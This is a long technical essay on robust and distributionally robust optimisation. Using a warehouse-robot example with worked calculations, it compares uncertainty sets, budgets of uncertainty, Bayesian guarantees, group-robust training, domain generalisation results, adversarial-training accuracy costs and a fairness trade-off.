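For realistic problems with many unknowns, this supports the objection. A ball large enough to be sure of containing the true distribution may be too large for its guarantee to be useful. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the formula over-conservative and advise users to choose the radius by testing different values on held-out or resampled data. One of their three reasons is that the worst-case value may still be a valid bound when the true distribution is outside the ball.

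### Guarantees that do not need containment

A calculation shows how much smaller a set can be if it only has to protect one result. Suppose the robot follows a fixed route through ten corridors, and the designer's estimates of the ten travel times have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of one minute. The designer wants an upper limit on the total time that holds with 95% probability, and uses a ball of radius r around the ten estimates as the uncertainty set. By the formula for ellipsoids, the worst case over the ball adds r√10 minutes to the estimated total.

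| Purpose of the ball | Radius | Minutes added | Contains the true times | Limit on total holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the true times | 4.28 | 13.5 | 95% | over 99.99% |
| Limit the total time | 1.645 | 5.2 | 1.2% | 95% |

The smaller ball almost never contains the true travel times, yet its limit holds exactly as often as the designer asked. The ten errors together usually form a vector too long to fit in the ball, but the total depends only on that vector's component in one direction, which is usually shorter because errors in different corridors partly cancel.

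*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) reports the same effect in a simulation. A retailer has 30 records of past demand and wants to know its expected loss from ordering 30 units. Lam tried two sizes of ball around the recorded frequencies and counted how often, in 1,000 simulated data sets, the true expected loss fell between the lowest and highest expected losses over the ball. The target rate was 95%. With a ball large enough to contain the true distribution 95% of the time in large samples, the rate was 99.6% when demand had 5 possible levels and 100% when it had 10 or more. With a ball sized for a single unknown number, the rate was between 94.1% and 95.4%.

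But the route and the order were fixed before anyone saw the data. An optimiser uses the data to choose, which favours options whose errors make them look better than they are. Suppose the ten corridors are alternatives that all truly take 10 minutes, and the designer picks the one with the lowest estimate. That estimate will be too low by 1.5 minutes on average. A margin of 1.645 minutes covers any given corridor 95% of the time, but it covers the chosen one only if it covers all ten, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A Seldonian algorithm has to test its candidate on separate data for the same reason.

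Lam addresses the problem by enlarging the ball until the bound holds for all available decisions simultaneously. This ball can still have a low or even zero probability of containing the true distribution, because the available decisions are usually far more limited than the ways a distribution can be wrong. The guarantee is approximate, improves with more data, and assumes that the records are independent and come from the distribution that will apply in future.

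Rui Gao later proved that, for a finite sample of size n, a Wasserstein ball with radius proportional to n^(−1/2) is enough to bound the true loss, apart from small remainder terms, if losses vary smoothly enough and the candidate solutions are not too varied. Halving the radius then takes four times as much data in any number of dimensions. The proof does not show that the ball contains the true distribution, which would be impossible at that radius in high dimensions.

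### What a prior can replace

Another way to handle the choice of solution is to treat the environment as random. A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each environment before any data arrive, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015) uses this approach to define a posterior guarantee, which requires every solution that satisfies the robust constraint to also satisfy the true constraint with posterior probability at least 1 − ε.

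This works even though the solution depends on the data, because once the data are fixed, so is the posterior, and a bound that holds for each solution also holds for the chosen one. In the example of the ten corridors, if the designer's prior correctly reflected that they all take about the same time, the posterior would already correct for most of the error in the lowest estimate.

Gupta compares sets built as confidence regions with the smallest set that has this guarantee. He proves that, with plenty of data, the confidence regions are larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of unknown parameters. He also constructs sets that are larger than the smallest by only a small constant factor. In tests on investment portfolios, these sets performed significantly better than existing ones.

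The result assumes that a finite number of parameters determine the true distribution and that the constraint function is concave in those parameters. An expected loss is linear in the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes, so it meets the concavity condition. Gupta shows that if the guarantee must hold for even one particular convex quadratic function, the set has to be about as large as a confidence region. The expected return of a policy is not generally concave in the parameters, so his result does not directly cover sequential decisions.

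Petrik and Russell extend the idea to sequential decisions by working on one state and action at a time. Suppose a robot has tried a ramp ten times, and only reaching the top has any value. Using counts from one of their examples, I assume it stayed at the bottom 3 times, slid into a wall 2 times and reached the top 5 times. The standard confidence region with δ = 0.1 has a radius of 1.05, large enough to include a model in which the robot never reaches the top, so the worst case is zero. With a uniform prior over distributions of the three outcomes, the posterior probability that the robot reaches the top at least 22% of the time is about 97%.

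The designer can therefore use an uncertainty set with a single member, a model in which the robot has a 22% chance of reaching the top. This model is almost certainly not the true one, but with the required probability, its value is a lower bound on the true value. Part of the gain comes from the prior and part from no longer requiring the set to contain the true model.

In a full problem, the values of the next states are not known in advance and depend on the uncertainty sets. Petrik and Russell's algorithm starts with a guess for these values and builds the smallest sets that are safe for that guess. It then solves the robust problem, which gives new values. If the sets are not safe for the new values, the algorithm adds those values to the list the sets must be safe for, enlarges the sets and solves the problem again. This process may never finish, so Petrik and Russell suggest using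 ordinary Bayesian regions for any state and action that remain unsafe after a fixed number of rounds.

Petrik and Russell tested the method on a single decision with five possible next states, using 200 simulated data sets of each size. The target allowed bounds to be too high 5% of the time. Bounds from confidence regions were never too high, while the new method's bounds were tighter and too high in the intended 5% of cases. In two complete sequential problems, one about controlling a growing animal population, the new method's bounds were again tighter but never too high, so even its sets were larger than necessary. However, for the single decision, they drew the true environments from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the test does not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

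The probability in a posterior guarantee also means something different, as Gupta explains with the example of a manager who sets stock levels for many products. Under the usual guarantee, among products with the same true demand, at most a share ε will run out because of misleading sales records. Under the posterior guarantee, the same limit applies among products with the same sales records, whose true demand may differ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2024 survey of the field, leaves out posterior guarantees because it covers worst-case performance and classes them as average-case.

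Suppose 4% of the warehouses with a given set of records freeze in winter, and the robot is dangerous in all of those. A posterior guarantee at the 5% level still holds, because only 4% of the group fail. It doesn't protect the owner of a warehouse that freezes, however often they collect the data again. Gupta also proves that, as data accumulate, solutions from his sets often satisfy the usual guarantee too, but a designer with few records cannot rely on that.

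### Sets built from beliefs

A designer can also include every environment that remains plausible under a posterior and optimise for the worst of them. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* does this for common families of distributions, on the grounds that minimising expected loss under the posterior can lead to poor decisions when data are scarce or noisy.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the idea to an idealised learning agent. The agent has a countable list of models of the world. At each step it ranks them by posterior probability, takes models from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward over those models is highest. It can also hand control to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe.

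The β needed to keep the true model in the agent's set depends on that model's prior probability, w. If the data come from the true model, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δw is at most δ. A model can be missing from the set only if the models ranked above it have a combined probability of more than β. So if β is at least 1 − δw, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.9995. An agent that gave the true model a much smaller prior probability would need a β even closer to 1, which would make it more pessimistic.

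Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause events of a kind that has never happened. Roughly, this is because until an event happens, the data cannot rule out a model in which it leads to no further reward. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The designer does not have to list the dangerous events, which partly answers the objection about the crowded corridor. But the agent's list of models must include the true one, and no practical system can compute with a list broad enough to make that likely.

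In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and co-workers proposed a related check on individual actions. Suppose a theory with posterior probability 0.95 gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a theory with posterior probability 0.05 gives it a 40% chance. The average is about 2.1%, which might seem acceptable. Their cautious bound is instead based on a theory that is plausible and predicts a high chance of harm, and a system that used 40% as its estimate would probably reject the action. They prove bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, again assuming that the system gives that theory a nonzero prior probability. They leave open how to compute such bounds for realistic systems.

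Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel weaken this assumption in their 2024 and 2025 work. Each hypothesis assigns every decision a set of distributions, and the environment may pick any member of that set at each step, even adversarially. One hypothesis about the robot might specify only that Medium averages at least 4 deliveries an hour when the lights are on, and leave the behaviour of pedestrians open. Appel and Kosoy prove limits on the learner's total regret relative to the best result that the true hypothesis guarantees. Some hypothesis must still be true, but a vague hypothesis is much more likely to be true than an exact model. Vague hypotheses also guarantee less, and the 2025 results do not address how to compute the decisions efficiently.

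### A set around a poor estimate

Many of these sets surround a single estimate, and critics have asked what such a set is worth if the estimate is badly wrong. The longest argument about this concerns info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim does not ask the user to say how large the uncertainty set should be. The user gives an estimate of the environment and a minimum acceptable result r. The robustness of a solution θ is then

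the largest α such that f(θ, e) ≥ r for every e within distance α of the estimate

and the user picks the solution with the largest α. This seems to avoid the containment objection, because nobody has to claim that the truth lies within any particular distance.

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, replied that the method examines only values near an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, is likely to be substantially wrong. Suppose crowding in a building can range from 0 to 30 people a minute, and the estimate is 2. Route A is acceptable up to 5. Route B is acceptable up to 4 and again above 6, when staff open a second door. A has a robustness of 3 and B of 2, so the method selects A. But B is acceptable over 28 of the 30 units in the range, and A over only 5. If the true figure is 20, for example, only B is acceptable.

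Ben-Haim and Sniedovich also disagree about whether info-gap theory is a form of Wald's maximin rule. Ben-Haim says it is not, because it looks for an acceptable result instead of the best worst case, and a worst case over unlimited possibilities would be unlimited too. Sniedovich showed that the method can be written as a maximin problem, which seems correct, since the user maximises α subject to a constraint that must hold throughout a set. However, the classification matters less than the objection about the estimate. A defender can fairly say that the estimate is the best one available and that it is useful to know how far off it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. This helps when the user has some idea of the likely error, but under severe uncertainty the user has none.

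A Wasserstein ball also surrounds an estimate, but a theorem connects its radius to the estimate's likely error. The theorem assumes that the records come from the environment where the system will work. If they come from a different environment, nothing connects the radius to the true error, so Sniedovich's criticism applies to the ball too.

### Images outside the training set

Adversarial training provides some evidence about what happens outside an uncertainty set. It usually protects a model only against small changes to each pixel. Shifting a picture of a black letter on white paper by one pixel changes some pixels at the letter's edge from black to white, which puts the image far outside the set even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

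In 2019 Daniel Kang and co-workers trained image classifiers against one kind of change and tested them against others, including slight warping of the image. They found that robustness to one kind did not always carry over to another, and sometimes made the classifiers less robust to it. In a second study, they introduced attacks that adjust simulated fog or snow to cause errors, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

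These results support Thomas and colleagues on one point, since the set that researchers found convenient to write down left out changes that matter in practice. They are weaker evidence about robust optimisation in general, because adversarial training only approximates the worst case and the tests used images that an attacker had chosen to be damaging, which is not how ordinary fog arises. In the earlier investment example, returns held up well outside the set because independent errors mostly cancelled, whereas an attacker chooses errors that add up.

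## What does a larger uncertainty set cost?

Adding environments to an uncertainty set makes it more likely to contain the true one, but can also lower robust optimisation's guaranteed result. The table shows what happens to the warehouse robot as the designer adds environments one at a time.

| Uncertainty set | Choice | Guaranteed deliveries per hour | Deliveries on a dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
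| Dry | Fast | 10 | 10 |
| Dry, wet | Medium | 7 | 8 |
| Dry, wet, icy | Slow | 5 | 5 |
| Dry, wet, icy, crowded corridor | Medium | 2 | 8 |

The guarantee never rises as the set grows, because adding environments can only lower a solution's minimum or leave it unchanged. A lower guarantee is not always a loss, though, because the guarantee of 5 was false if the robot may have to use the corridor.

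The main drawback is conservatism, the performance a designer gives up in likely environments to protect against unlikely ones. With the original probabilities, Slow averages 5 deliveries an hour and Fast averages 8.95, so protecting against ice reduces the average by 44%. Conservatism does not always grow with the set. Adding the corridor changes the choice from Slow back to Medium, which makes three more deliveries an hour than Slow on a dry floor. The loss depends on which environment sets the worst case, so a designer who wants to reduce it has to know which members of the set are implausible.

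### A budget for how many things go wrong

A box-shaped uncertainty set includes the case in which every unknown takes its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a limit on how many unknowns can take their worst values together. This limit, Γ, is known as the budget of uncertainty.

Suppose a plan x must satisfy Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, and each of the n coefficients aⱼ lies within dⱼ of its estimate āⱼ. For a whole number Γ, the robust constraint is

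Σ āⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

With Γ = 0 this is the ordinary constraint, and with Γ = n it protects against the whole box. If a trolley carries 100 parcels that each weigh 1 kg, give or take 0.1 kg, the designer must allow for 110 kg under the box, but only 103 kg with Γ = 30. Finding the Γ largest terms is a linear programme, so a linear problem stays linear when the designer adds this protection.

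More than Γ coefficients may be wrong in practice, and the constraint will often still hold because some errors cancel. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of violation is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n)

For n = 100 and Γ = 30, this is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

The proof is short. Write cⱼ for dⱼ|xⱼ|, and let zⱼ, between −1 and 1, be the error in coefficient j as a fraction of its range, counted as positive when it makes the constraint harder to meet. Call the Γ largest terms protected, and let c be the smallest of them. The constraint can fail only if Σ cⱼzⱼ exceeds the sum of the protected cⱼ. Rearranging and dividing by c shows that this requires

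(sum of zⱼ over protected terms) + (sum of (cⱼ/c)zⱼ over the rest) > Γ

The left side is a sum of n independent errors with weights of at most 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound.

The bound also shows when a budget is useful. To keep the probability of violation below 1%, Γ must be about 3√n:

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget needed | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
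| 100 | 30.3 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 303 | 3% |

The designer gains almost nothing over the box with ten unknowns, but with thousands, most of the box's safety margin is unnecessary. An ellipsoid reduces the margin by a similar amount. Bertsimas and colleagues report an upper bound of exp(−Ω²/2) on the probability of violating the constraint for an ellipsoid of size Ω. Setting Ω = 3 therefore gives the same 1.1% bound, and for the trolley it adds the same 3 kg.

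Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one faulty scale weighed all 100 parcels, giving them the same error, equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The load then exceeds 103 kg whenever that error is more than three-tenths of its maximum, which has a probability of 35%. The budget excludes the case in which all the errors are large at once, which is the case a common cause produces.

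Budgeted sets remain among the most popular in practice, according to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026), which lists uses in inventory planning, power generation and vehicle routing. In *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026), a budget means that a seller need not set prices as if demand for every product were at its worst at the same time. But lowering the budget Γ does not always make the solution less conservative. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems the solution stops changing once Γ passes a threshold, so a moderate budget can be as conservative as the full box.

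### Unrelated failures in sequential problems

Rectangular sets have the same fault as the box, because they let the worst case occur in every state at once. Suppose a robot's route passes through ten corridors that each take 1 minute when clear and 3 when blocked. A rectangular set allows all ten to be blocked, so the worst-case time is 30 minutes. If at most two can be blocked, it is 14 minutes. "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", a 2012 paper by Shie Mannor and co-workers, studies limits of this kind. A robot that can see blockages could still plan by recursion if its state included the number that had occurred, but that makes the problem larger.

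Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use volume to show how much rectangularity enlarges an uncertainty set. If the plausible environments form a ball, the smallest rectangular set around it resembles a cube, and most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, where every error is large. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25% of the cube.

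This comparison exaggerates how much more conservative the larger set is, because the worst case depends on how far the set extends in the harmful direction, not on its volume. Suppose ten errors are added with equal weight. If each can range from −1 to 1, the set is a cube and the worst total is 10. Over the ball of radius 1 inside that cube, the worst total is √10, or about 3.2. The cube has about 400 times the ball's volume, but its worst total is only about three times as large.

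Kumar and colleagues replace the separate limits with a single limit β on the size of all the transition errors together. They show that this set is a union of rectangular sets, each corresponding to one way of sharing β among the states and actions. For a fixed policy, they derive

worst-case return = estimated return − γ × max over b and k of ⟨k, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩)

Here b gives the share of the error at each state and action, and k describes which next states gain or lose probability. The vector v contains the estimated values of the states, d measures how often the policy visits each state and action, and v_b is the value the policy would have if b were its reward. The worst model therefore concentrates the errors at the states and actions the policy visits often and makes valuable next states less likely.

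For small errors the denominator is close to 1, so the reduction in the penalty is easy to estimate. If a policy spends equal time in 100 state-action pairs and β limits the square root of the sum of squared errors, the penalty is about a tenth of what it would be if every pair could have an error of β at the same time.

Evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, but Kumar and colleagues argue that this result does not apply to theirs, because the hardness proof requires sets with many linear constraints. They also report that their algorithm for finding the worst model is much better than a brute-force search. But they assume β is too small to produce a negative probability, and that assumption would need modification for any model in which some transitions are impossible. Finding the best policy also involves more than evaluating a given one.

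Other algorithms alternate between searching for a bad transition model and improving the policy against it. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) reviews this work and cites a method by Li and co-workers that is guaranteed to converge for non-rectangular sets, with an additional factor in the convergence rate. It also cites a 2026 challenge to a condition that such proofs often use to show that gradual improvement leads to the best policy. So designers can now avoid some of the conservatism of rectangular sets, though not yet for every set they might want.

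### Reweighting every example

In classification, a large enough uncertainty set can remove all the benefit of robust training. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied sets that contain every reweighting of the training distribution within a divergence δ of it.

A classifier is either right or wrong about each example. The worst reweighting moves as much probability as it can onto the wrong ones, and how much it can move depends only on their total share, p. With the Pearson divergence, which averages the squared changes in weight, the worst-case error works out as

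p + √(δp(1 − p))

until it reaches 100%. For δ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 10% becomes 31% and one of 20% becomes 48%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole family of divergences they study, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. Choosing a classifier by its worst-case error is then the same as choosing it by its ordinary error.

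This ranking ignores how errors are distributed across groups. Suppose 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children. One classifier misclassifies 10% of each group, while another misclassifies 2% of adults and 82% of children. Both have an ordinary error of 10% and a worst-case error of 31%, but the second would be useless in a children's hospital.

Training normally uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, so the robust and ordinary objectives can differ. But Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, robust training still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For models with a single numerical output, they also show that wherever robust training settles, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle too. A steeper loss gives more weight to the examples the model gets most wrong, including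 mislabelled ones. Robust training can still be useful for predicting quantities, because the loss that matters in use can be the same one used in training.

Their remedy is a smaller set in which only the proportions of specified groups can change. They compared the methods on eight data sets using linear models. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary error, then the worst error when the class proportions change within a limit, both in per cent.

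| Data set | Ordinary training | Any reweighting | Reweighting by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Phishing | 6.1 / 7.6 | 6.4 / 8.2 | 6.0 / 6.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

On Adult, the smaller set reduced the worst-case error by 11 points and raised the ordinary error by 3. On Satimage, it raised the ordinary error by 7 points without reducing the worst-case error. The larger set was rarely worth using, and on Satimage it was worse than ordinary training on both measures.

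### Training for the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar restriction to large neural networks. The designer divides the training data into groups, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so training minimises the highest average loss of any group.

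In one of their tasks, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show one over land. A network can therefore do well on average by looking at the background. Another task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. The third is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, where words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

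With standard settings, robust training made almost no difference to accuracy on the worst group in two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was already close to zero for every group and the robust objective could barely reduce it. The errors appeared only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training early or penalised large weights much more strongly, so that the network could no longer fit every training example and lowering the loss on one group meant raising it on another. The table gives test accuracy after they tuned these settings.

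| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, robust | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Robust training lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the mixture of groups changes in deployment. For birds, robust training has the higher overall accuracy if about 11% or more of the deployment images come from the ordinary network's worst group and the rest follow the training mixture. For hair colour, the threshold is 5%.

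These figures are the best evidence for using a small set chosen with knowledge of the problem. They also depend on the designer knowing which misleading feature to guard against and labelling every training example by group. Sagawa and colleagues report that imperfect groups can still work, but a feature nobody has thought of may not correspond to any group.

Simpler methods matched much of the gain. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, giving rare groups more weight achieved 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of birds, though it failed on the sentence task. In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and co-workers found that balancing the data was competitive with more elaborate methods. Polina Kirichenko and co-workers found that retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on a small balanced data set also matched much of the gain. Both results suggest that knowing the groups matters more than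 solving a worst-case problem over them.

### Testing on a new domain

A harder test uses data unlike any of the training groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed from seven image-classification data sets, each containing several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one of a data set's domains and tested on the one left out. They gave nine algorithms the same network designs and the same number of tries at choosing settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

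Across seven data sets, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and group robust training 65.5%. The best of the other methods reached 67.2%. Most of the 1.5-point gap comes from one data set, DomainNet, where robust training scored 33.7% and ordinary training 41.2%. On five of the other six, the two were within 0.6 points. A plausible reason is that DomainNet includes rough doodles and cluttered infographics, which are hard for any network. Robust training gives more weight to domains with high errors even if those errors cannot be reduced much. Measuring regret is meant to correct this fault.

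The comparison is evidence that protection against known groups does not necessarily extend to unknown ones, and that it can reduce performance. It does not refute the worst-case guarantee, because a new domain is generally not a mixture of the training domains and so lies outside the uncertainty set. The main score is also an average over test domains, whereas robust training aims to improve the result on the worst one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the standard DomainBed data sets have only four to six domains each, too few to compare methods meaningfully on their worst results.

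Researchers still treat ordinary training as a strong baseline. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing. Some newer methods do better, but only slightly. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training with one standard network averages 59.8% on four data sets, and a newer method, SAGM, averages 61.9%. Ordinary training with a different network also averages 61.9%, so changing the network helped as much as changing the objective.

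Other recent results are similarly mixed. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gains at least two points on each of three data sets when most of the network is frozen. When the whole network is trained, it scores 95.0% in a test on one held-out domain, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that its method usually improves on ordinary training, but only marginally or not at all with the largest pretrained networks. Better general-purpose networks seem to provide some of the improvement that special training objectives were meant to provide.

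### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. In experiments by Madry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an ordinary network was about 95% accurate on unaltered images. An adversarially trained network was 87% accurate on the same images and 46% accurate under a strong attack.

Dimitris Tsipras and co-workers argued in 2018 that such a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, using a simple classification problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is almost pure noise, but its mean has the same sign as the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches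 the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and co-workers proved that, in this problem, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under it, however much data it has.

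The proof shows that an uncertainty set can be large enough to make useful information unusable, but not that the sets used for photographs are that large. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and co-workers measured the distances between images in several data sets, including CIFAR-10, and found that images of different classes differed by more than the usual attacks can change an image. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on those images, and the observed loss of accuracy may come from how networks learn.

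In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and co-workers introduced TRADES, a method that gives designers more control over how much ordinary accuracy they give up for robustness. It minimises the ordinary loss plus a weight times the largest change in the network's predictions that an attacker can cause. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 1 gave 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.1% under attack, while a weight of 6 gave 84.9% and 56.6%. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and co-workers had reached about 94% and 74% with larger networks and far more training images, many of them synthetic. Much of the early drop in accuracy was therefore avoidable without shrinking the uncertainty set. The remaining 20-point gap between the two figures shows that even very small changes to an image are still hard to defend against.

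### A target in place of a set size

Choosing Γ, β or the radius of a ball requires the designer to decide how much uncertainty to allow for, and the resulting loss of performance becomes clear only after solving the problem. Daniel Zhuoyu Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou reversed this order in *Robust Satisficing* (2023). The user states an acceptable result τ, for instance 20% below the best result in the estimated environment. The method then finds the solution with the smallest k for which

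f(θ, e) ≥ τ − k × (distance from e to the estimate), for every e

The number k, called fragility, limits how quickly performance can fall below the target as the environment moves away from the estimate. Info-gap theory also starts from an acceptable result but, unlike fragility, ignores how badly a solution fails beyond the distance at which it first misses the target.

Suppose the warehouse designer expects a dry floor and judges the wet floor to be at distance 1, the icy floor at 3 and the crowded corridor at 5. Fast makes 10 deliveries an hour on a dry floor, so the owner accepts a target of 8. The table shows the shortfall from that target divided by the distance.

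| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor | Icy floor | Corridor | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | meets target | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Medium | meets target | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Slow | misses target | – | – | – | none |

The method picks Medium. It rules out Slow in advance because Slow misses the target even when the estimate is right. Robust optimisation with an uncertainty set that included the icy floor would have picked Slow and lost half the deliveries on a dry floor.

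Long and co-workers use probability distributions and the Wasserstein distance. They report that, in tests on investment portfolios and on distributing stock across a network, their solutions did better on new data than those from robust optimisation by various measures. The target is also something a warehouse owner can judge, which is rarely true of a radius.

The designer still has to supply the distances, and the choice of speed can depend on them. If the corridor were at distance 1, Fast would have a fragility of 5 and Medium a fragility of 6, so the method would pick Fast. An environment in which every speed fails is also still a problem. A flooded floor at distance 2 would give both Fast and Medium a fragility of 4, so the method would rank them equally.

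## Does robustness settle the trade-off between performance and harm?

A robust method protects a solution's score against an unknown environment, but the user still has to decide how much of that score to give up for less harm. Thomas and colleagues call this need to choose the most significant limitation of robust optimisation as a way to prevent undesirable behaviour, and rank it above the difficulty of defining a small uncertainty set.

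Suppose the warehouse robot has the better tyres that let Fast make 6 deliveries an hour on ice. Its owner has worked out, for each speed, the highest number of collisions an hour it could cause on any listed floor.

| Speed | Fewest deliveries | Most collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 1 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 |

Slow is better than Medium on both measures, so nobody should choose Medium. Fast makes one more delivery than Slow but causes three more collisions, and the table doesn't show whether the extra delivery is worth it. If the owner subtracts a penalty of λ from the number of deliveries for each collision, Fast scores higher when λ is below 1/3 and Slow scores higher when it is above. The owner could instead keep the measures separate and find the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Both Fast and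 Slow are on the frontier, so the owner still has to choose between them. Thomas and colleagues argue that choosing a point on the frontier amounts to choosing λ.

### An accurate but unfair predictor

Thomas and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés to illustrate the difficulty. Half the applicants belong to group A, whose aptitudes average 1, and half to group B, whose aptitudes average −1. Within each group, aptitude has a variance of 1. Each résumé's score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise, also with variance 1. The program predicts aptitude by multiplying this score by a slope θ.

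The undesirable behaviour is a gap d between the groups' average errors, where an error is the prediction minus the true aptitude. Predictions average θ for group A and −θ for group B, so the average errors are θ − 1 and 1 − θ. The size of the gap and the average squared error are therefore

|d| = 2(1 − θ)

squared error = 2(1 − θ)² + θ²

The squared error is smallest at θ = 2/3. The program then underrates group A by 0.33 on average and overrates group B by the same amount, so the gap is 0.67. Thomas and colleagues found the same average gap when they fitted lines to 10,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 applicants each.

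The gap between the groups arises because résumés are noisy, so the most accurate prediction is closer to the overall average than the résumé score is. The usual explanations for a biased program don't apply, since the groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and the program never sees an applicant's group. A straight line is the most accurate predictor possible here, and more data would not change its slope. With enough data, a separate line for each group would remove the gap, but the program would need to know each new applicant's group, which a résumé may not state.

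A user can instead add a penalty λ|d| to the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (2 + λ)/3, up to a maximum of 1.

| λ | Slope | Gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.425 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A user who will accept a gap of 0.1 needs λ = 0.85. Half that weight leaves a gap almost four times too large, while double removes the gap completely and makes the squared error 10% higher than necessary. (Thomas and colleagues give a λ of about 4.9 for this example, which does not follow from their formula. It is closer to the 4.25 that a penalty on the squared gap would need.)

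The user normally cannot produce such a table, because it depends on the true distribution of aptitudes and noise. When data are scarce, a line with no gap among the recorded applicants may have a large one among new applicants, so even a very large λ does not guarantee a small gap.

### How robustness changes the weight

Thomas and colleagues do not add an uncertainty set to this example, but the calculation is short. Suppose the designer doesn't know how noisy résumés are and treats any noise variance from 0.5 to 2 as possible. For every slope, the worst case is a variance of 2, so the robust program minimises

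2(1 − θ)² + 2θ²

The best slope is 1/2 and the gap grows to 1.0, so the robust predictor is less fair than the ordinary one. Because noisier résumés are weaker evidence, the program moves its predictions further towards the overall average, which increases the gap.

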